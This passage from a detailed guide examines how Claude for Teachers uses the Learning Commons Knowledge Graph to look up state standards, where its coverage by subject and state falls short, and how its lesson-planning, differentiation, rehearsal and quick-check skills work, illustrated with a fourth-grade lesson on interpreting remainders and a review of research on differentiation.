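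2. **Learning components.** Claude sends the identifier and gets a list of smaller skills. These might include writing an equation for a word problem and deciding what a remainder means in context. The teacher can now choose one of them for a single lesson, since the whole standard would take much longer.
3. **Earlier standards.** Claude sends the identifier again, with the direction "backward." A likely result is the grade 3 standard on word problems with two steps. If students struggle with the vans, the teacher can check whether they can manage two steps when there is no remainder.
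4. **Curriculum lessons.** Claude uses the identifier to find Illustrative Mathematics lessons that teach the standard. This should work because California's standard has a Common Core counterpart with the same code and content.
5. **Lesson materials.** Claude picks a lesson and retrieves the notes for its activities, sample student responses and the order of lessons in the unit.
6. **Misconceptions.** Claude asks what students tend to get wrong. A useful result would describe a student who answers "4 remainder 2" when asked how many vans to book.

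The fourth step is less precise than it looks. Learning Commons' *Learning components* explains that the database links components and lessons only to the standard, not directly to each other. The results for 4.OA.A.3 can therefore include both a lesson on writing equations and a lesson on remainders, and Claude has to read the descriptions or materials to tell them apart.

The sixth step can draw on two sources of different quality. The database first searches for notes that Illustrative Mathematics wrote for its own activities. If it finds none, it searches a collection from Eedi, which makes diagnostic questions, for learning goals worded like the standard. Learning Commons warns that these matches are approximate and advises checking them. A teacher could reasonably trust a note attached to a lesson on remainders more than a misconception that the database found through similar wording.

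Schools that use Illustrative Mathematics get the most from these queries. The teacher has to tell Claude which unit and lesson number the class has reached, and Claude can then find that lesson and see what comes before and after it.

### Tracing a grade 8 social studies standard

Suppose a California teacher asks for a grade 8 lesson on the movement to abolish slavery. California has a standard on this, with more specific standards under it, including one on the movement's leaders. Claude searches California's social studies standards for "abolish" and "slavery" and gets the standard's wording, grade and identifier, along with the more specific standards.

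The remaining queries add almost nothing. Learning components cover only mathematics and early English, so the query for them returns an out-of-range error for this standard. The query for earlier and later standards also returns an error, and the query for misconceptions works only for mathematics. The database has no social studies curriculum to search for lessons.

Claude can still write a full plan, because the lesson-planning skill works with or without the database, according to Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Plan Creation*. But everything except the standard has to come from Claude's training or the teacher's own materials, including what students should already know about slavery and the Constitution, which sources to use and which misunderstandings to expect.

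The teacher may not notice the difference. When the connector is missing, the skill adds a footer that begins "Generated without the Learning Commons Knowledge Graph," as an outside developer explains in Glama's *k12-lesson-toolkit-for-claude-code*. In the social studies example, the connector is present and has returned a real standard, so the footer probably wouldn't appear, and the finished plan could look as well sourced as the one on remainders.

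### Coverage by subject and grade

The table combines the dataset list in Learning Commons' *Introduction* with later additions from the release notes and the query documentation.

| | Mathematics | English | Science | Social studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards text | K-12, all 50 states and Washington, D.C. | K-12, all 50 states and D.C. | K-12, all 50 states and D.C. | K-12, all 50 states and D.C. |
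| Learning components | K-12, Common Core and more than 40 state sets | K-2 only, Common Core, 11 states and D.C. | None | None |
| Earlier and later standards | K-12, through the Common Core | None | None | None |
| Published lessons | K-12, Illustrative Mathematics | None | K-12, OpenSciEd, with approved access | None |
| Misconceptions | Illustrative Mathematics, then Eedi | None | None | None |

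Even within a covered subject, what Claude finds depends on the state. A first-grade teacher in Illinois gets the text of a reading standard and the smaller skills within it, but a teacher in Los Angeles gets only the text, because California isn't among the 11 states with English components. Claude could look up the Common Core version for the California teacher, but would then need to compare its wording with California's.

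A state can also lose coverage when it updates its standards. When Learning Commons added new versions of several states' standards on August 4, it warned that all its learning components were still linked to the old ones. The query for standard text returns current standards, so a teacher could get the new wording without any learning components. Learning Commons added Minnesota's new mathematics standards on August 27. It has since added or revised mathematics components for more than a dozen states, but its release notes don't list any for Minnesota. A fourth-grade teacher there may get little more for mathematics than the California teacher got for social studies.

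The six queries don't return everything in the database. For example, they don't include a new dataset that estimates how hard students find each mathematics component and Common Core standard, for grades 3 to 8 and high school. These estimates would help a teacher decide which part of 4.OA.A.3 needs a second day of teaching.

### How far OpenSciEd is included

OpenSciEd publishes free, full-course science materials. According to the Dana Center's *Improving the Supply of and Demand for High-Quality K-12 Science Instructional Materials*, it began in response to the shortage of good open materials for the Next Generation Science Standards, which many states use. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Langreo in July that Claude for Teachers provided access to OpenSciEd and Illustrative Mathematics through Learning Commons.

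It isn't clear how much of OpenSciEd teachers get. Learning Commons added it to the interface for outside developers only after September 22 and limits it to organizations with approved access. Others get an error or an empty result. Anthropic presumably has approval, since it advertises the curriculum. Claude can choose OpenSciEd as the publisher in the lessons query, so a science teacher should at least get lesson titles, descriptions and positions in the course. But in the release notes, the query for full lesson materials is described only for Illustrative Mathematics.

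A science teacher may also have trouble finding those lessons by state standard. The lessons query accepts a state standard only if it has an exact Common Core equivalent, and the Common Core has no science standards. Claude should instead search for the multi-state version of the standard and use its identifier, or search for the lesson by title. If Claude finds no OpenSciEd lessons for a California standard, the teacher can ask it to try both methods.

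### Why state standards go through the Common Core

Illustrative Mathematics' lessons link to the Common Core, not to each state's standards. To get from a state standard to a lesson, the database first finds the matching Common Core standard by comparing the standards' learning components.

Learning Commons measures the overlap with a Jaccard score, which is the number of components two standards share divided by the total number of distinct components across both. If a state standard has 5 components, a Common Core standard has 6, and they share 4, there are 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 distinct components, so the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. A score of 1 means the two standards have exactly the same components, even if their wording differs.

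At 0.57, Claude can still get earlier and later standards, marked as partial matches, but it can't get lessons from the state standard because that query requires an exact equivalent. The state standard in this example has one component that the Common Core standard lacks, and the Common Core standard has two that the state standard lacks. The requirement is cautious, since a lesson for the Common Core standard might teach one of its two extra skills but not the one that only the state standard includes.

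The rule also hides lessons that a teacher could easily adapt. To find them, Claude can look up the nearest Common Core standard directly and search with its identifier. It should then tell the teacher which standard it used and what the state's version adds or leaves out.

The scores depend on how carefully people have broken down the standards into components. Until June 18, duplicate components made some scores inaccurate. Learning Commons also mistakenly removed the links between Texas's mathematics standards and the Common Core, which were missing from May 27 until July 2, 12 days before Claude for Teachers launched. Texas never adopted the Common Core, so its teachers depend on those links more than most.

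### Counts from the public data

The toolkit on Glama, a directory of AI connectors, is a substitute for people who want to use Anthropic's teaching skills without a Claude for Teachers account. It runs on Learning Commons' public data export, and its developer counted what the export contains.

The only record of which standards come before others, across 13 grades, is a set of 757 "builds towards" links between Common Core mathematics standards. The lessons link to 561 standards, none of them California's own. Of California's 1,467 mathematics standards, 525 (about 36%) connect to a published lesson through the Common Core. The other 942 don't connect to any, in most cases because they have no link to the Common Core.

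This share is surprisingly low for a state that adopted the Common Core, but it doesn't mean that 64% of the mathematics California students learn has no lesson. The database stores headings in the same form as standards, so some of the 942 may be headings rather than standards. Learning Commons has also linked more California standards to components since September, which should have raised the share.

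The teachers' connector could also give different results from the export. The toolkit may count partial matches that the official lessons query would reject. The connector can also draw on data about student misconceptions from Illustrative Mathematics and Eedi, which the export didn't contain. Glama is useful evidence of how the database is put together, but its 36% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that Claude will find a lesson.

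### How an empty result can mislead

An empty result can mean that nothing exists, that Claude used the wrong form of a code, that a link is missing, or that the account lacks access. These causes look the same unless the database adds an explanation.

In the developer's example from high school geometry, the substitute server returns a standard on the side ratios of right triangles for the code HSG-SRT.C.6. The codes G-SRT.6 and HSG-SRT.6, which a teacher might well use for the same standard, return nothing and give no error. Claude could then tell the teacher that California has no such standard, or write the wording from memory and carry on.

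The official server has some protection against this. It recognizes alternative codes for some standards, and Claude can search by keyword, so a search for "right triangles" should find the geometry standard. The server also returns an error when Claude asks for the components of a standard it doesn't cover, and an explanation when it finds no earlier or later standards.

However, a mathematics standard with no recorded misconceptions returns just an empty list. Claude shouldn't conclude from this that students find the topic easy, or from the lack of an earlier standard that they need no preparation.

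A teacher can ask Claude which queries it made, which returned nothing, and whether it tried keywords or the Common Core version. If the search didn't return the standard itself, the safest fix is to paste in its wording from the state's website.

### Is the link to standards worth having?

The trace of 4.OA.A.3 supports the view of Dylan Kane, the Colorado teacher who cares less about a standard's text than about its connections and parts. A teacher wouldn't get much help with the vans problem from the wording alone, but could use the smaller skills and the grade 3 standard to decide where to start and what to check. The database includes these connections and parts for mathematics, but for science, social studies and English after grade 2 it has mostly the text, which Kane considers the least useful part.

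Kane may also be right that a well-prompted model can manage without the database, at least for the Common Core. People have written a lot about those standards and the Coherence Map is free online, so a model probably learned much of this material in training. It is more likely to need help with a state standard that was recently revised or that few people have written about, but the database often has less to offer there because Learning Commons has put most of its detail into standards Claude was already likely to handle well.

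Sandra Liu Huang of Learning Commons contrasts guessing with knowing. That contrast fits the wording of a standard, which is on record, but it is too strong for the order of standards. In Learning Commons' *Learning progressions*, a "builds towards" link means that doing well on one standard makes success on another more likely, though students don't strictly have to learn them in that order. The links are specialists' considered judgments, and a good teacher might disagree with some of them.

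Huang's better argument is about scale. She told Langreo that it is hard for one teacher to keep all the connections straight for every student. A teacher with some students two grades behind in division and others ready for grade 5 would have to trace several paths at once, which a database does well. Kane might reply with his other worry, that these tools could de-skill newer teachers, who may never learn what comes before a standard if they always have Claude look it up.

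In his essay for Cognitive Resonance, Benjamin Riley objects on political grounds, worrying that the database amounts to de facto national standards. The database doesn't change any state's standards, but the way its links work gives his worry more support than he offered.

The mathematics data is organized around the Common Core. The default search includes it, it contains all the links between earlier and later standards, and state standards connect to lessons only through it. The database has no direct links between one state's standards and another's. Claude is therefore more useful in states that stayed close to the Common Core than in states that left it or never joined. If teachers come to rely on the lessons that are easiest to find, classrooms in different states could become more alike without any legislature voting for it.

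This influence could spread beyond Anthropic's users, because Learning Commons has since made the same database available in ChatGPT for K-12 Teachers. It would still be much weaker than a mandate, because states set the standards, districts choose the curriculum, and teachers can ignore any lesson Claude finds. A smaller, practical risk that teachers can check more easily is that a lesson may not match their state's standard. Illustrative Mathematics wrote its lessons for the Common Core, so a Texas teacher who gets one should compare it with the wording of the Texas standard.

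## From a teacher's request to a finished lesson plan

Once Claude has found the standard, the lesson planning skill gives it instructions for turning that standard into a plan and a set of handouts. A teacher doesn't have to ask for the skill by name, because Claude should load it whenever someone has a topic or standard in mind and needs new teaching material. Learning Commons lists phrases that should work, such as "math lesson plan," "mini-lesson" and "phonics lesson," including some that don't mention a plan, such as "need to teach photosynthesis tomorrow."

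### Which requests start the skill

Learning Commons (2026) instructs AI models not to load the skill when the teacher wants only grading, a rubric, feedback on an assessment, a quiz or the text of a standard. A teacher who asks only for ten questions on remainders will therefore get questions written without the skill's rules. The rules should apply if the teacher asks for a lesson that ends with a short quiz.

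The skill is only for new lessons. Claude has other skills for adapting a lesson and for rehearsing one, and Learning Commons has since published another that checks an existing plan against the standards it cites and corrects the plan. Claude chooses a skill based on the teacher's wording, so "help me with my remainders lesson" could lead to any of them. Requests like "plan a new lesson" or "adapt the attached lesson" are more likely to lead to the right one.

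The phrase "unit plan" also starts the skill, but the skill produces documents for only a single lesson. A whole unit takes much more work. The outside developer of the substitute toolkit on Glama, woodfordintegrations-collab, used an AI agent to build a two-week geometry unit with ten lessons (*k12-lesson-toolkit-standards-server*). The lessons, tests and diagrams took about three hours, after more than six hours of research and design. A teacher who wants a unit from Claude will probably do better to agree on the lesson sequence first, then request the lessons one at a time.

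### How Claude builds the plan

1. **Subject file.** Claude opens a reference file for mathematics, English, science or social studies. The file covers teaching methods, lesson structures for different grades, and what to do when the teacher names a curriculum. Learning Commons treats skipping this step as a critical failure.
2. **Lookup.** Claude queries Knowledge Graph before it drafts anything.
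3. **Master file.** Claude writes the whole lesson into one structured file in JSON, a format that stores each piece of content under a label.
4. **Documents.** From that file, Claude produces a lesson plan for the teacher, materials for the students, and an observation template, which is a form for recording what students do during the lesson.

The master file should keep the documents consistent, so that the worksheet has the same numbers as the plan, but only while the teacher makes changes through Claude. A teacher who edits the plan in Word has to make the same change on the worksheet by hand.

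At launch, the skill's scripts turned the master file into documents and produced editable Word versions once the teacher confirmed. Claude can now create documents directly in apps that support it, with the scripts as a backup. Learning Commons warns that the same request can therefore produce different file types in different apps. Diagrams need a separate check because the Glama developer found that the original format could not include images, which is tolerable in a history lesson but "useless for geometry." Creating documents directly may have fixed this.

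On August 28, Anthropic made the student materials more accessible and added a step to help the teacher prepare to teach the new lesson.

There are only four subject files. Claude can still write a lesson for an art or Spanish teacher, but it has no file designed for those subjects. Claude could also use the wrong file for a lesson that crosses subjects. If students will graph the growth of bean plants, for example, the teacher should say whether the goal is to learn about graphs or about plants.

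### What to put in the request

Anthropic suggests telling Claude the grade, the subject and where the class is in the unit. Claude may already know the state from the account setup, but a teacher with several grades, or one who has changed schools, should state these details anyway. A few more are worth adding:

| What to include | What it changes in the lesson |
|---|---|
| Grade | The difficulty of the numbers and texts, and the lesson structure Claude chooses |
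| State | The official wording and code that Claude looks up |
| Standard or topic | The goal. A code points to one standard, while a topic can match several |
| Curriculum and place in the unit | The methods and vocabulary, and what the lesson assumes students already know |
| Minutes available | The number of phases and how many problems fit |
| Needs of the class | The reading level, the supports on the worksheet, and which mistakes get the most attention |
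| Practical limits | Whether students work on paper, on devices or with objects |

If one of these is missing, Claude usually guesses it. Alcock's *Claude for K-12 Teachers* gives the example of a request for a seventh-grade science lesson about ecosystems. Claude guesses the length, the curriculum, the reading level, the available technology, the form of assessment and what students already know. The guesses are usually plausible, which Alcock considers part of the problem, because a wrong one doesn't stand out in an otherwise decent lesson.

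Alcock recommends having Claude interview the teacher and saving the answers as a file in a Project, a workspace that keeps documents and instructions between conversations. The Project holds what stays the same, such as the curriculum and the usual lesson length, so each request covers only that day's lesson. The setup is worth the effort for someone who plans with Claude every week. Alcock warns that Claude may not reread every line of the file before each answer, so teachers should repeat anything essential in the request.

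For the needs of the class, a general description such as "about a third of the class still draws pictures to divide" is enough.

### A vague request and a full one

A teacher can start the skill by asking for "a lesson on remainders for fourth grade." But two of the Common Core's grade 4 standards mention remainders. One is about calculating them, and the other, 4.OA.A.3, includes interpreting them in word problems. With only that request to go on, Claude could reasonably write a lesson on long division for a class that has already finished the topic.

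A fuller request might read: "Plan a new 45-minute lesson for my fourth graders in California on interpreting remainders, which is part of 4.OA.A.3. We use our district's own math curriculum, and I've attached the unit overview and yesterday's lesson. Students can divide and find a remainder, but many don't say what it stands for. Several are still learning English. I can print one page per student, and we won't have devices."

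This request takes a minute or two to write, and most of its sentences keep Claude from making a bad guess. With these details, Claude can leave out the division lesson, keep the worksheet to one page and support students who may understand the mathematics but not the story. The attachments show which methods the class has used.

Learning Commons wants Claude to ask for missing information before it writes a lesson, but it also designed the skill to deliver finished documents in the first reply. These aims conflict when a teacher's request is short. A teacher who would rather answer questions than correct a draft can add, "Before you write, ask me about anything that would change the lesson."

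The civil rights lesson that disappointed Benjamin Riley seems to have come from a fairly vague request. His essay for Cognitive Resonance mentions no grade, lesson length or curriculum. The bland result is still a fault, since many busy teachers will type much the same thing, but his test is limited as evidence of what a careful request would produce.

Riley then told Claude that he taught in a conservative state and that many of his students' parents supported Donald Trump, and asked how he should teach the lesson. According to Riley, Claude's displayed reasoning separated the history from contemporary political issues. He objects that this is itself a political choice and discourages teachers from connecting the past to the present. Some teachers would want the separation, while others would think it ruined the lesson. A detail about the community can change what students learn as well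 as how they learn it, so a teacher who mentions one should also say whether to connect the history to the present.

### The rules for every lesson

The plan has to quote the standard in full, not just give its code or a paraphrase. For example, paraphrasing 4.OA.A.3 as "students will divide with remainders" leaves out that students must also interpret the remainders. According to Learning Commons, the other documents have to use the same wording too.

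Claude divides the lesson into phases, gives each a length in minutes, and labels who is doing what, so that a teacher who glances at the plan mid-lesson can quickly find the next thing to do. The times are estimates, since Claude doesn't know how long a class takes to settle down or hand out paper.

Each misconception has three parts: what the student does, the thinking behind it and how the teacher should respond. Learning Commons rejects the phrase "some students may struggle," which would fit any lesson. Outside mathematics, Claude has to supply the misconceptions itself.

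Claude also lists "look-fors," things a teacher can see or hear during the lesson, and repeats them on the observation template. For example, a look-for would be "says that the 10 means students, not buses" rather than "understands remainders."

At least one task must ask students to explain their reasoning, judge a strategy or connect two ways of showing an idea. The student materials also need at least one open-ended or reflective question. The plan should include a note for the teacher on which parts not to change and why. This last rule may be the most useful, since teachers nearly always change a plan and can't easily tell which parts of someone else's are essential.

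All of these are instructions to a language model, which can fail to follow them. Learning Commons says results vary between runs and advises keeping a person involved.

### How the lesson differs by subject

| Subject | Lesson model |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | A central problem, called an anchor task, and discussion of how students solved it |
| English | Methods based on the science of reading, the body of research on how children learn to read |
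| Science | An event or observation that students try to explain, leading to arguments from evidence and, in high school, longer investigations |
| Social studies | A question worth arguing about, sources to answer it with, and the background knowledge students need to read them |

Under the English model, lessons from kindergarten through second grade can't use three-cueing, a long-disputed method that encourages children to work out an unfamiliar word from its meaning, the sentence structure and the look of the word. Supporters of phonics argue that this teaches children to guess words instead of sounding them out. Teachers at schools that still use cueing can expect Claude's lessons to conflict with it.

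A science lesson plan must label three kinds of learning goal from the Next Generation Science Standards: a scientific practice, an idea from the subject, and a concept that applies across the sciences, such as cause and effect. In a lesson on why a puddle disappears, students might plan a test, learn about evaporation, and trace how heat causes the change.

Social studies questions have students first work out what a source says, then who made it and why, then whether other sources agree, and only then argue a position. For the grade 8 lesson on abolition, they might read a speech by Frederick Douglass, ask who his audience was, compare the speech with a newspaper report of the same meeting, and then argue about how abolitionists changed minds. This order partly answers Riley's complaint because it gives a less experienced teacher something firmer to follow, but it doesn't supply the historical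 knowledge needed to answer students' questions.

### An example: 45 minutes on interpreting remainders

The lesson below answers the fuller request above. It follows the published rules but isn't actual output from Claude. The plan would open with the complete text of 4.OA.A.3, then narrow it to the day's goal, which is for students to decide what a remainder means in a word problem and use it to answer the question.

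In the anchor task, five classes of 26 students are going to a museum in buses that seat 40. How many buses does the school need?

| Minutes | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 0-5: Launch | Reads the story aloud and asks whether three buses would be enough | Estimate that there are at least 5 × 25 = 125 students, while three buses seat 120 |
| 5-17: Anchor task | Asks how many buses the school needs, and walks around without confirming any answers | Work in pairs, write *s* = 5 × 26 for the number of students, then draw the buses or count up by 40 |
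| 17-29: Discussion | Puts up three answers, "3 remainder 10," "3" and "4," and asks which one to give the bus company | Explain what the 3 and the 10 stand for, and why the school needs a fourth bus |
| 29-39: New questions | Keeps the numbers and asks how many buses will be full, and how many students will ride in the last one if the others fill up first | Answer 3 and 10, then write a new story for 130 ÷ 40 |
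| 39-45: Exit ticket | Hands out one problem and collects the answers | Work alone |

There are 130 students. Three buses take 120 of them and leave 10 behind, so the school needs four. The plan would prepare the teacher for these mistakes:

| What the student does | Likely thinking | Teacher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "3 remainder 10" | The problem is over when the division is over | "What would you tell the bus company?" |
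| Answers 3 | 10 is less than half of 40, so round down | "Where will the last 10 students sit?" |
| Later says that 4 buses will be full | The first answer showed that you always round up | "Draw the buses. How many students are in each one?" |

The observation template would have room for a tally beside three things to look for: the student says the 10 stands for students, explains why a fourth bus has to come, and gives a different answer when the question changes from buses needed to full buses. The teacher can count these without writing down names. For students still learning English, the worksheet could include a picture of a bus with its 40 seats marked and the sentence starter "The 10 stands for ...".

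In the exit ticket, a baker makes four trays of 15 muffins and packs them in boxes of 8. Students work out how many full boxes the baker can sell and what happens to the rest. The 60 muffins fill 7 boxes, with 4 left over. A student who learned only to round up will answer 8. Another question about buses wouldn't reveal that mistake, because rounding up would give the right answer.

The two most important notes for the teacher would be about what to cut and which numbers to use. If time runs short, students can skip writing their own stories, but not the phase that asks new questions about the same numbers, because that is where they see that what to do with the remainder depends on the story. Changing the numbers can also remove the remainder the lesson needs. A teacher might decide that 40 seats is too few for a school bus and change it to 65, but 130 students fill exactly two buses of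 65.

Giving each bus 40 seats also keeps the calculation easy. Fourth graders normally divide by one-digit numbers, but they can already count 40, 80, 120, 160, so they can work out 130 ÷ 40 and concentrate on what the remainder means. With 37 seats there would still be a remainder, but the lesson would become calculation practice.

Claude might also try to fit in too much. Under the mathematics rules, a lesson should cover the full range of problems in its standard, and remainders are only one part of 4.OA.A.3. The bus problem touches on each of the other parts only once. A teacher who wants to spend the whole period on remainders should say so in the request, as the example does by calling the topic "part of" the standard.

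### Choosing the curriculum Claude works from

A teacher whose school uses Illustrative Mathematics or OpenSciEd should name the curriculum and the lesson in the request, because the skill has instructions specific to these two curricula. Anthropic says Claude doesn't reproduce a curriculum wholesale, so a teacher who wants the published lesson should get it from the publisher.

Naming a curriculum that doesn't have its own instructions helps much less. Learning Commons says that Claude then falls back on general best practice. Claude may recognize a popular textbook's title from its training and imitate the style, but it won't know from the title what tomorrow's lesson contains. In the paper-strip class from the first example, Claude could still give away the rule for adding fractions if the teacher only named the textbook.

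Uploading material solves most of this problem. The unit overview shows what the class is working toward, and the previous lesson shows which methods and words students know. Those two documents are usually more useful than the whole book, and quicker to check for student information. The teacher should also confirm that the publisher's license allows the upload, since many textbooks are copyrighted.

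A teacher with no set curriculum, or a weak one, can let Claude draw on the open materials. A published activity may depend on something from an earlier lesson that this class never had, so it helps to ask Claude which lesson it drew on and what students need to know beforehand.

If the curriculum already has a good lesson for tomorrow, the teacher would be better off adapting or rehearsing it than planning a new one. Replacing it gives up the publisher's sequence for no clear gain.

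### What happens when the connector is missing

The connector can be missing because a district never turned it on, or because someone is using the published skill outside Claude for Teachers. Without the connector, Claude still writes the lesson, but from general knowledge. According to Learning Commons, it should not cite the database or credit a curriculum it hasn't retrieved.

The plan also carries the footer that begins "Generated without the Learning Commons Knowledge Graph." According to the Glama developer, its second sentence is "Standards and misconceptions reflect general best practice." The developer considers this disclosure honest engineering, and it is better than letting a teacher assume that Claude looked everything up.

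The second sentence is too mild, though. A misconception can reflect general best practice, but a standard is an official text with exact wording, which Claude may get wrong. The skill still requires Claude to quote the standard in full, so a plan can open with a standard quoted from memory and have its only warning at the end.

A teacher who sees the notice should compare the standard with the state's document before relying on the rest of the plan, because a mistake in the standard could affect the goal, the tasks and the exit ticket. Teachers in a district account can check beforehand whether the connector is on by asking Claude to look up one standard.

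## Adapting a lesson and preparing to teach it

Teachers often already have a lesson, from their curriculum or from Claude, but need to adapt it for students at different levels. Claude for Teachers has one skill for doing this, another for rehearsing the lesson, and a third for checking what students learned from it.

### One lesson in, four documents out

To use the differentiation skill, a teacher uploads a lesson, links to one, or refers to one from earlier in the conversation. According to Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Differentiation*, Claude returns a plan for the teacher and three worksheets, for students below, at, and above grade level. The plan explains what Claude kept the same across the worksheets and why it chose each support. The skill draws on the work of Carol Ann Tomlinson, an education researcher who wants teachers to plan for differences between students before the lesson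 starts.

Sandra Liu Huang of Learning Commons said on a podcast with Anthropic's Drew Bent that AI tools tend to approximate differentiation by giving some students last year's work and others next year's. Learning Commons wrote three rules to prevent this and similar mistakes. The table's last column applies them to the bus problem from the remainder lesson, in which 130 students travel in buses that seat 40.

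| Rule | Mistake it should prevent | Example of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Every worksheet keeps the full standard | Students who are behind get an easier task and never practice grade-level work | Changing 130 students to 120, which fills three buses exactly and removes the remainder |
| Supports help students think without thinking for them | A hint gives away the part students were meant to work out | "If there is a remainder, add one bus" |
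| Vocabulary help, pictures and sentence starters go on every worksheet | Only the weaker students get help, which marks them out | Printing the picture of the bus on one worksheet only |

The three worksheets could look like this, though this example isn't actual output from Claude. All three begin with the same problem: "Five classes of 26 students are going to a museum in buses that seat 40. How many buses does the school need? Explain how you know." They also include the same picture of a bus with its seats marked and the sentence starter "The school needs ___ buses because ...".

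| Worksheet | What it adds | What students still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Below grade level | The start of an equation, *s* = ___ × ___, and a table that begins with 1 bus, 40 seats and 2 buses, 80 seats | The number of students, where to stop the table, and what to do about the last 10 students |
| At grade level | Nothing | How to set up the problem, which method to use and what the remainder means |
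| Above grade level | "What are the smallest and largest numbers of students that would need exactly four buses? Do they both leave a remainder when you divide by 40?" | The numbers are 121 and 160, and 160 leaves no remainder because it fills all four buses |

The extra question for advanced students uses the same buses and no grade 5 mathematics, so those students can still join the class discussion. The worksheet for students below grade level has the most to read, and its table and equation could make the task harder for a student who can divide but reads slowly. That student may do better with the middle worksheet and someone to read the problem aloud.

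Keeping the standard the same also doesn't teach a student what they missed earlier. A student who can't yet multiply 5 by 26 will get stuck before reaching the remainder. In mathematics, Claude can look up the earlier standard, but the teacher still has to find time to teach it.

### Anthropic's claim that differentiation works

Research on differentiation is less consistent than Anthropic suggested at launch, when it wrote that decades of research show practices like it "reliably improve student achievement." This is partly because people use "differentiation" for everything from adaptive software to separate classes.

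*Effective Differentiation Practices* (Deunk, Smale-Jacobse and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 studies of language and mathematics in primary schools. Computerized systems and differentiation within a broader school program both produced small to moderate gains. Grouping students by ability, in separate classes or within one class, had a small negative effect on low-ability students and no effect on the others.

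Earlier reviews reported more favorable results for grouping within a class, the practice closest to handing out three worksheets. Deunk and colleagues summarize four of them, by Slavin (1987), Kulik (1992), Lou and colleagues (1996), and Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues (2016), the last of which pooled older reviews. The effects below are in standard deviations. An effect of +0.25 would move a student from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile.

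| Review | Overall | Low ability | Average ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavin | +0.32 | Positive, no figure | Positive, no figure | Positive, no figure |
| Kulik | +0.25 | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Lou and colleagues | +0.12 | −0.60 | +0.51 | +0.09 |
| Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.19 | +0.29 |

The figures from Lou and colleagues look so different partly because they compare groups of similar students with small mixed groups, not with whole-class teaching. Both kinds of small group did better than whole-class teaching, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from working in a small group. The −0.60 effect is large, and means that a typical low-ability student in a group of similar students would score at about the 27th percentile of low-ability students in mixed groups.

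Lou and colleagues also found that grouping helped more when teachers changed their instruction for each group than when they gave every group the same lesson. This is a good argument for Claude's skill, since teachers who are short of time tend to skip writing three versions of a worksheet. But the worksheets are only part of changing the instruction, and the teacher still has to teach all three groups.

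More recent summaries are cautious. *Within class attainment grouping*, from the British research charity the Education Endowment Foundation, estimates that grouping students by attainment within a class adds two months of progress on average, down from an earlier estimate of three, and calls the evidence "very limited." For older students, *Differentiated Instruction in Secondary Education* found only 12 studies from a ten-year period, most with small to moderate positive effects.

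Anthropic could fairly say that differentiation often helps a little when teachers change how they teach as well as how they group students, but "reliably" is too strong. None of these reviews tested worksheets written by a language model.

The main objection to sorting students into three levels is that being labeled low can have lasting effects on how students are taught and how they see themselves. Deunk and colleagues describe a concern that teachers expect less of low groups and teach them less, and that children from poor families are placed in them before they have shown what they can do. New Zealand's Education Review Office cites studies in which grouping may have discouraged low achievers from believing that effort would help. In Australian mathematics classes, students in low groups reported poor teaching and feeling disempowered, according to Evidence for Learning's *Within-class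 achievement grouping*.

A recent English study counts against the assumption that sorting students by attainment always discourages the weakest. Tes' *Low prior attainers not harmed by learning in sets, EEF finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 69 schools that taught mathematics in separate classes by attainment with 28 similar schools that used mixed classes. Students with low earlier scores made similar progress either way, and were more confident in the separate classes. High scorers made about two months less progress in mixed classes. The study compared whole classes in the first two years of secondary school, so it can't show what happens when fourth graders in one room get different worksheets.

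According to *Mixed-achievement math classrooms are a net negative*, extra work for high achievers in the mixed classes that researchers observed was often unrelated to the lesson and rarely came up in discussion. The question about 121 and 160 students on the worksheet above grade level could easily end up just as separate from the lesson if the teacher never discusses it with the whole class.

Claude's rules address low expectations in the written lesson materials, but they can't stop a teacher from giving a child the same kind of worksheet every day for the whole school year. The best protection is to choose each student's worksheet based on their recent work on the topic and to change the assignments often, since a student who struggles with remainders may be ahead in geometry.

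### Rehearsing a lesson with student work

The lesson preparation skill is for a teacher who has a lesson and wants to feel ready to teach it. Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Prep* describes the conversation as the product. Claude shows the teacher one small piece of sample student work and waits for the teacher to interpret it before giving its own interpretation. It can also write a short, optional note at the end.

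The samples contrast work that meets the goal with work that nearly does. For the bus problem, Claude might first show the answer "130 ÷ 40 is 3 remainder 10. You go up one, so 4 buses." After the teacher responds, it might show "3 buses hold 120 kids. 10 kids still need seats, so 4 buses."

Both answers are correct, but the first student may have learned to round up every time, while the second has connected the remainder to the story. The teacher can find out by asking the first student how many of the buses will be full, and it helps to prepare that question the night before.

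Making the teacher go first matters because a confident explanation is easy to agree with. It also partly answers Dylan Kane's worry about de-skilling newer teachers, because those teachers have to practice the judgment themselves. Learning Commons scores the skill on whether Claude keeps to this order.

Another rubric covers teachers' theories about individual students. If a teacher writes that a student "never reads the question," Claude shouldn't agree or build on the idea, because it has seen at most a few sentences about that student and its agreement could make a hunch feel like a diagnosis.

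The samples are still guesses about what students will do. A teacher who has taught the lesson before should tell Claude what went wrong last time, without naming anyone.

### Short checks in mathematics

The check-for-understanding skill writes one to three questions that show what students have understood and what to teach next. Anthropic released it for mathematics only, and Learning Commons' *K-12 Check for Understanding* still lists no other subject. Student Achievement Partners, which made the Coherence Map, helped refine the skill.

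Claude produces a student version with only the questions and a teacher version with the answers and a guide to interpreting them. According to Learning Commons, Claude is instructed to stick to one learning component and to base the wrong answers on documented student errors. The muffin problem from the remainder lesson could become a multiple-choice question: "A baker has 60 muffins and packs them in boxes of 8. How many full boxes can the baker sell?"

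| Answer | What it may reveal | What the teacher could do next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The student knows that 4 muffins don't fill a box | Ask how many boxes it takes to hold every muffin |
| 8 | The student rounds up whatever the question is | Have the student draw the last box |
| 4 | The student gives the remainder as the answer | Ask what the 4 counts |
| 7 remainder 4 | The student stops when the division is done | Ask what the baker would write on the order |

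One multiple-choice question is weak evidence that students understand. If all 26 students in a class guessed on a question with four choices, six or seven would probably pick the right answer. Asking for a sentence of explanation makes guesses easier to spot, though the explanations take longer to read.

The instructions also forbid words such as "weak," "behind," "low" and "struggling," and tell Claude to describe what the student does instead, which is kinder and more useful. "Rounds up whatever the question is" gives a teacher something to work on, unlike "weak on remainders." The differentiation skill uses the label "below grade level," which fits badly with this rule, so teachers may want to check the worksheets for it before printing them.

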